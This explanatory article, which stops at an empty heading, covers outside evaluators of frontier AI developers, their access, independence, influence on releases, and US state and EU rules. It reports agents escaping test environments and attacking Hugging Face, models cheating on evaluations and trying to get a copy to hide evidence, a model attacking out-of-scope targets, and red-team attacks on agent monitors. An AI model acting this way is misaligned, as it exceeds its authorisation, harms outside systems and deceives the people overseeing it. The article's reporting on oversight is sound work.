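# Independent evaluators of frontier AI, and whether they should become mandatory gatekeepers

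## Outside evaluators of frontier AI and what would make them gatekeepers

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's AI models or reviews its safety claims and practices. These evaluators assess frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen such evaluators worldwide.

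Until 2026, outside evaluators worked almost entirely by invitation. Developers chose which evaluators to let in, for how long, and what they could see. In autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, six technology companies signed a White House accord that mentions external auditors, and California's governor signed two bills on private verification of AI companies. Whether outside evaluators should have legal power over the release of AI models is now a practical political question. The answer depends a good deal on what evaluators do and what people mean by "gatekeeper".

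### Four kinds of work

The oldest kind is the capability test. An evaluator gives a model tasks in a worrying field, such as hacking, biology or long stretches of unsupervised work, and records how far it gets. A poor result means little unless the evaluator has helped the model do its best. As TIME described in an early profile of METR, the best-known evaluator, its researchers look for the prompts that bring out a model's best performance, give it useful tools and train it further on the skills being tested. If the model still fails, they can be fairly confident that it will also fail once released. Evaluators often report results as success rates. When the American and British government institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the model completed 90% of the non-expert hacking tasks and 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's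 *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Some outside evaluations cover a model's bad behavior as well as its capabilities. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of deception, scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend) and attempts to subvert oversight, along with tests of autonomy, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

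Evaluators also review risk reports, much as referees review scientific papers. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its current models are. In its review of Anthropic's pilot report, published in October 2025, METR drew on nonpublic evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model and built its safeguards. Someone who has only the finished model can check little of that. Reviews also take time. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, dates its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report to 20 October and 5 November.

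A third kind of work assesses a whole company. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Why donate?* describes as a pilot, assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a developer operate in ways nobody there intended. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Narrower exercises test one part of a company's defences. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both cases. Work of this sort covers internal deployment, when a developer uses a model for its own purposes, often before any public release. A test timed to a product launch can miss that period, and METR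 argued as early as January 2025 that testing before public release was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

Incident investigations begin after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a third researcher then examined what the agents had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site over three visits, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. That is thin coverage for such a serious event, and the investigators acknowledged the limitation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR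 later took on a second inquiry, into cases in which Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

### METR and the other evaluators

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years there as a researcher. She told TIME that she thought a neutral outside body should develop evaluations, and that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and expected to do more good from outside. She started alone at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI-safety organisation, and her project was called ARC Evals. Its first question was whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, acquiring computing power and running more copies. METR's *Research* page lists a post of 17 March 2023 on ARC's evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude.

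In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as a separate nonprofit. It also set out the elements of "responsible scaling policies" that September. These are company rules that tie planned safeguards to measured capabilities. METR notes that many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. METR therefore helped shape the kind of commitment that outsiders now want to see checked for compliance.

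TIME counted 20 employees at METR after the separation. In September 2026 Business Standard cited a figure of about 35, and in November METR's staff page listed 27 technical and six operations staff, besides its leadership and policy people. Donors supply most of its money, and Barnes has said that the shortage is of researchers, even though METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it advises the European AI Office under a small contract, but this work gives it no authority over developers.

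CNBC describes the small evaluators as mostly nonprofits, but the field also includes companies, government institutes and bodies that work on evaluation practice itself.

| Organisation | What it is | Main work in this field |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Research lab | Tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Research on AI behaviour and on how developers test for it |
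| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Tests of biological capabilities |
| Goodfire | Company | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model |
| Irregular | Company | Security and hacking tests |
| Accenture | Consulting firm | Model and safeguard testing through Faculty, its specialist AI business |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public body | Government testing and research |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Public body within the Commerce Department | Government testing; successor to the US AI Safety Institute |
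| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Nonprofit | Research and standards for auditing AI developers |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Industry group | Brings evaluators together; Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs it |

A government evaluator does not automatically have power over a developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with these bodies as voluntary, so for most purposes the two institutes are in the same position as METR.

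### Advice, required audit and approval power

Evaluators can have three degrees of authority. The lowest is advisory, meaning the evaluator reports its findings and the developer may legally ignore them. Nearly all the work described so far is advisory.

A required audit is an outside assessment that the law obliges a developer to obtain, whether or not a bad result blocks anything. The obvious model is financial audit, in which a listed company must have an outside firm examine its accounts, but a critical opinion does not in itself close the business. Approval power goes further, giving an assessor legal authority to stop a model from being trained, used or released until the assessor is satisfied. Drug regulators hold a similar power over new medicines. Critics of the present arrangement told CNBC (2026) that letting AI companies write their own rules is like letting drug makers sell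 products without regulatory clearance.

The word "gatekeeper" is used loosely. CNBC's headline applied it to evaluators when none of them had legal power to hold back a model. In the stricter sense, a gatekeeper is a body whose consent or certificate a developer needs, in law or in practice, before it can proceed. An evaluator with approval power is always a gatekeeper. One that carries out required audits is a gatekeeper only if the results have consequences, for instance if insurers or large customers refuse to deal with a company that lacks a clean audit. One that only gives advice could be a gatekeeper only if the developer had bound itself to follow that advice. People who say they favour "mandatory evaluation" can therefore disagree about almost everything that would follow from it.

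Access is different from authority, and the autumn's announcements made the two easy to confuse. An embedded evaluator is a third party whose staff work inside the developer with access close to that of an employee. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic likens the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for a supervisor with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic have a desk, company hardware and a right to publish.

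### Whose interests an evaluator might come to serve

An overseer is captured when it has come to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of another narrow group. In the debate about evaluators, people use "capture" to mean three different worries.

The most familiar risk is capture by the companies evaluated. An evaluator that relies on developers for fees, access or future invitations has a reason to go easy on them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable finding. Freedman worried in the same report that evaluators dependent on AI companies for revenue would start rubber-stamping. He proposes government oversight of the evaluators, and he has an interest in doing so because Fathom promotes a scheme of government-licensed private verifiers.

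An evaluator can refuse company money and still answer to a narrow circle of people who share donors, former employers and convictions about which dangers matter. If most people who can do the work believe that loss of control over AI is the chief danger, they will tend to design tests for that and may, without any dishonesty, give less thought to other harms or to the drawbacks of delay. The circle is hard to widen because the expertise is scarce. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right knowledge will probably have crossed paths in their careers. METR discloses close personal relationships between some of its staff and employees of AI companies.

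Large firms could also capture the mandate and use it against rivals. Compulsory evaluation takes time and money, which a company with billions in revenue can spare more easily than a start-up can. An incumbent may therefore welcome a requirement for reasons that have little to do with safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed California's two bills, but the endorsements alone are poor evidence of their motives, because a firm seeking an advantage and a firm that sincerely wanted rules would be equally likely to endorse them.

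Reducing one kind of capture can increase another. Replacing company fees with philanthropy makes evaluators less dependent on developers but more dependent on donors. Hiring a large consulting firm brings in people from outside the usual circle, but one such firm, Accenture, already has a separate business partnership with Anthropic.

### Autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow the advance of AI models. The first step in his plan was to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge the same day and spoke of "employee-like access". The pledges came shortly after the Hugging Face attack and after researchers had left Anthropic with public warnings about the technology.

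Within a week, Anthropic named Accenture as a partner. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), dated 18 September, announced that Faculty would lead the work and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

On 29 September President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The accord is voluntary and includes a promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator. In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, who the company said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni also described a climate of fear among his former colleagues,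 which OpenAI disputed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first embedded team with employee-like access, from METR, on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto their findings. Its other partnerships, including the one with Accenture that it had announced first, were at an early stage and gave more limited access.

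OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will examine the company's own alignment tests for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role looks closer to contract research than to outside scrutiny.

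Critics said the programme fell short of what Altman had described in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gave the company credit for acting voluntarily and choosing credible partners, but concluded that it had still not done what Altman promised.

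## How an evaluator's findings reach a release decision

Developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, and the embedded programmes of autumn 2026 do not change that. An outside evaluator can affect the decision only by changing what the developer knows or what the public will later learn. The usual process has seven steps, though the last two often happen on the same day.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
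|---|---|---|
| Agreement on scope | The two sides settle the questions, the timetable and the terms of confidentiality | Both, though the developer can simply decline |
| Delivery of a model version | The developer opens access to one or more versions of the model | Developer |
| Testing | The evaluator runs its tests within the access it has | Evaluator |
| Private report | The evaluator sends its findings or advice to the developer | Evaluator |
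| Reply | The developer comments, and accepts or declines any recommendations | Developer |
| Release decision | The developer weighs the findings alongside its own tests and plans | Developer |
| Publication | The evaluator or the developer makes the results public | Evaluator, usually subject to the developer's review |

### Two evaluations before release

An evaluation's scope limits what can be concluded from its findings. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it examined whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research and development (R&D) at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that work while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its own policies, or assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended.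 If the results had been alarming, Anthropic would have had to work out for itself whether any of its rules applied.

Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model through its API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. METR used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) had received more in June for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the raw text of the model's reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier risk assessment.

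Even when an evaluator controls the testing, its conclusions may depend on the developer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks so often that METR considered none of its time-horizon estimates robust. METR instead used other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D. It also concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR said it had changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

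For Opus 5.5, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic then published the summary in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also gave the company's own determination that Opus 5.5 was far from able to substitute for its researchers, and that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing had produced findings "consistent with this determination". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the release on the same day, 22 September, and named METR and Frontier Design as outside testers.

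"Consistent with" is a modest claim. Anthropic cited METR's work to support its own judgement and did not describe METR's agreement as a condition of release. The summary came out with the model, so the public could not act on it before the release.

### The GPT-4 test in 2023

METR's earliest published evaluation, carried out as ARC Evals, had an even looser connection to release. OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of GPT-4, but not the one it deployed. The team also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material). The deployed version could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to limits ARC had seen in the earlier versions. When OpenAI was already deploying GPT-4, it wrote in the model's system card that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could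 reach a reliable judgement about the model's risky capabilities at launch.

Some people nevertheless mistook the exercise for an audit. METR later said that nobody should consider its tests of GPT-4, or its tests of Claude in the same period, to be audits. It called them informal pilots or research collaborations. A nondisclosure agreement covered everything, so the team had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and neither side formally expected the results to inform deployment. On the scale set out earlier, this was the weakest kind of advice, but people who heard that an outside group had "tested GPT-4" could easily think that someone had cleared it for release.

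### What OpenAI adopted in the gpt-oss review

The fullest published account of a developer responding to outside advice concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Anyone can download and modify open weights, so a developer cannot recall them if it later discovers a danger. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to find out before the release how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it to cause harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

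OpenAI asked METR (2025) to review the method of this experiment. OpenAI limited the recommendations to additional tests and ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities. They also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR read a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an earlier model that OpenAI had treated in the same way. It then questioned the researchers and sent 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as highly urgent, to the research team and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group.

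OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others, and listed both groups in an appendix to the model card. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's breakdown adds up to eight: five of seven recommendations on drawing out capabilities, two of six on extra evaluations, one of three requests for information, and none on mitigation, where METR had made one low-priority suggestion.

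Some of the changes were substantial. METR had paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a result there might have decided whether OpenAI classed a model as "High" capability. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overstated performance and reran all the models on it. It also added protocols with deliberately inserted errors to the training data, which made the hostile fine-tuning more likely to succeed. METR had also asked how often the model refused requests before and after fine-tuning, and which of its failures came from refusal rather than inability. OpenAI responded with several graphs for a version of gpt-oss-120b trained solely to stop refusing, and with details of that training.

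OpenAI only partly met METR's request for clear criteria for the "High" classification. It first said it made these judgements through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. This recommendation bore most directly on the release decision. OpenAI took much of the advice on how to measure the danger, but outsiders still could not tell what result would have changed the model's classification.

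The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below the High level in both biology and hacking. METR's advice made that result more credible, but there is no sign that the advice changed whether or when OpenAI released gpt-oss. The terms of the review gave METR no opportunity to argue for delay.

### Reviews that arrive after the release

Anthropic's risk reports follow a different timetable, because they often cover models already in use. Anthropic completed a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed that version, received a revised one on 3 March, and published reviews of both on 12 March, when Opus 4.6 was already on the market. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

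In May, METR published a much more critical review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how staff used them. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

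METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. It was reasonable to weigh the lack of such reports in May, but nobody deciding in February whether to release the model could have done so. METR again expected Anthropic to revise the report. Its review seems to have improved the published argument for a decision that Anthropic had already made.

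METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

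The second review went much deeper. Anthropic had set a threshold that Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, described as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by the time it reached this threshold, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development. Anthropic said in August that it did not believe it had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim. METR spent 11 weeks on the review and saw internal test scores, figures on how Anthropic trains its models, and staff surveys.

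METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to precede the danger, but the second casts doubt on Anthropic's own account of where it stood.

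In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. By simple arithmetic, that makes the AI-driven pace 1.8 times the old one, which is just under a doubling, and the gap is well within the margin of error. Anthropic's September statement that it saw no sustained doubling due to AI could therefore have been right, narrowly wrong or out of date by October.

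The first visible reactions came from outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and he endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. None of these reactions was a decision about a model. METR's judgement became public 16 weeks after the date it applied to, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

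### The Astra models

The UK AI Security Institute published findings from its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The institute tested the model in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means compromising a target through software the target relies on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Nobody had asked GPT-6 Astra for the attack, and the targets were outside its assignment.

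OpenAI began rolling Astra out to selected customers on 3 September, more than three weeks before these findings became public. The institute tested a pre-release version and may well have shared its results with OpenAI before publishing them, so the publication date does not establish when OpenAI learned of them. The tests ran in a simulated environment with the filters off, so they showed more about what the model would do unrestrained than about what a customer could make it do.

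Reuters covered the second event, also on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. A government institute found that one model attacked targets outside its assignment, and the developer held back the next model over a similar fault. The institute's work may have made OpenAI look harder for the problem, but the reported reason for the decision was OpenAI's internal testing.

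### Influence or mere sequence

Showing that an outside finding delayed a release requires evidence that the finding reached the developer before the decision, that the developer then changed its plans, and that the finding caused the change. None of the cases above meets all three conditions for a release. The gpt-oss review meets them for the design of safety tests, since METR made specific requests and OpenAI carried out many of them. The reviews of Anthropic's early 2026 reports come close for the wording of risk reports. The plans for GPT-6.1 Astra did change, but the reported cause was internal to the company.

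Another documented delay had a similar origin. Amodei has said that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their misuse for hacking. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei presented this as a costly choice by the company and credited no outside evaluator. He was defending Anthropic's record against a critic, so he had reason to emphasise the sacrifice. Even so, the episode suggests that developers sometimes hold back valuable models over safety concerns, and that they can decide to do so based on their own evidence.

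Outside findings may delay some releases without the public knowing. Much of the exchange between evaluator and developer is confidential, and a company that fixed a fault and postponed a launch by two weeks might have no reason to announce it. The public cases also include few disagreements about whether a model was safe enough. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of which METR labels as produced in partnership with developers. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation and both reviews of automated R&D, METR broadly agreed that the immediate danger was low, so those cases don't show what a developer would do if a trusted evaluator told it, a week before launch, that the model was too dangerous to release.

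### What a test at release misses

The acceleration METR found at Anthropic came largely from models that Anthropic used internally and no customer had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased systems, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is a weak measurement, but it leaves no doubt that employees were making serious use of the model. An evaluator who tests only models bound for release would miss these systems.

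Some of the harm that worries evaluators could also happen before a release. An AI agent might sabotage research, someone might steal the model, or the model might help build a successor faster than anyone can check it. Whether these succeed depends on the company's monitoring, the permissions it gives its agents and how its staff respond to warnings, and an evaluator can learn very little about those from ten days of API access.

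METR ran into a limit of pre-release evaluation with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told it about internal incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the company had noticed and reported these incidents, since that suggested it would also notice more serious misbehavior. But if a later model seemed to misbehave less, METR wrote, a traditional pre-release evaluation could not determine whether the model had improved or had become better at avoiding detection, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

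An assessment can instead follow the calendar. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered 16 February to 16 March, whether or not any launch was due. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's own review process before it deploys a model internally. The AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin has complained that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a second policy alongside its main safety policy, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange, Amodei defended the framework by saying the company needs flexibility.

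## What laws and agreements now require of outside evaluation

No law in force, bill in Congress or voluntary agreement gives a private evaluator a veto over an AI model. Illinois will require large developers to pay for a yearly audit, and the European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to outside testing, with exceptions. The other measures leave evaluation optional or have not become law. Public authorities can stop a model in some circumstances. The US government did so in June 2026 using export controls, which do not depend on an evaluator's findings.

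At the start of December 2026 the position was as follows.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Who receives the report | Can a bad result block release? | Authority of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Developer | European AI Office, through the developer's own report | Not by itself, but the European Commission can restrict a model | Close to a required audit, with exceptions |
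| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developer | Developer, with rules on reporting and publishing the results | No | Required audit |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation | Developer, if it wants an audit | No set recipient for audits; auditors report to the state on their methods | No | Advice |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors, from 2029 | The company seeking the audit | That company | No | Advice |
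| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Developer, if it uses an evaluator | No audit report required | No | Advice |
| Connecticut pilot | Companies that seek certification | Typically the company, from up to five approved verifiers | The company, which can use the certificate in court | No | Advice, with a legal benefit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large and very large frontier developers | Developer | Federal officials and participating states; the public sees a redacted audit | Only if the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Required audit |
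| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | Developer, from a federal register | Commerce Department, if the evaluator finds an imminent risk | Only if a federal judge orders it | Required audit |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies | Developer | No legal duty to report to anyone | No | Advice |

### Audits in Illinois and outside tests in Europe

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Like the earlier laws in California and New York, it requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Illinois goes further by requiring them to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing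 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold for large developers at more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

A compliance audit differs from most of what evaluators do now. Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works as intended. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework could pass it even if the framework is weak, so passing an audit would not show that a model was safe.

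The audit happens on a set schedule, and failing it does not suspend a release. Carahsoft lists civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to stop a valuable launch. Publicity may matter more. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises rules on the auditor's access to information and on how companies must report, keep and publish the results.

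The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how strict its audits will be. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must identify federal requirements at least as strict as its own, and complying with those could satisfy the Illinois duty. This includes the duty to be audited, though Congress has not passed an audit requirement.

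The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but not to hire outside evaluators. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds an expectation of outside evaluation. Developers sign the Code voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the Act.

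The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to internal tests. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable model already on the market, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could be important because there are only a few dozen evaluators worldwide.

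The signatory still decides what risk is acceptable. But it must send the European AI Office a report on the model that includes any available reports from outside evaluators or explains why none took part. For signatories, this is close to a required audit, because a breach could lead the AI Office to question whether they comply with binding law. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and has to show compliance by other means.

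### Where outside verification is optional

The California legislature's record shows that Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 and that it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. CIO Dive also reported that he signed it. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text and lists a 37–0 Senate vote on the last amendments. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, however, states that the bill failed this session.

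The AI Frontiers essay describes an earlier version of SB 813. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI models. If a certified model then caused injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Lawmakers removed that presumption, which was the main benefit in the earlier version.

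The final law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria and procedures for designating independent verification organisations, or IVOs. A designated IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding. The law expressly says that developers need not hire an IVO or undergo an audit to build or deploy a model.

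California's AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Registered auditors cannot seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, and they cannot take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but lawmakers dropped that rule. The responsible state agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

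The register may leave out much of the work that evaluators now do. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If the same definition applies to AB 1405, a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might not count as a covered audit. California has prepared rules for the AI audit market but does not require anyone to buy an audit.

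California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the mandatory audit among the features Illinois added to the California and New York template. A bill on the New York State Senate site would add third-party verification to New York's law, but its text shows only a referral to committee.

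Connecticut gives companies a stronger reason to volunteer. Under its pilot, the state consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. AI Frontiers reports that certification by an IVO would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. The pilot is part of a broad AI law passed in spring 2026. In May, the technology trade group CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but he signed it. Virginia has so far only told a state commission to study the IVO model.

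The White House accord covers outside evaluation, internal controls and board oversight, but no court can enforce its promises. The embedded programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI also rest on private agreements.

### The FRONTIER Act

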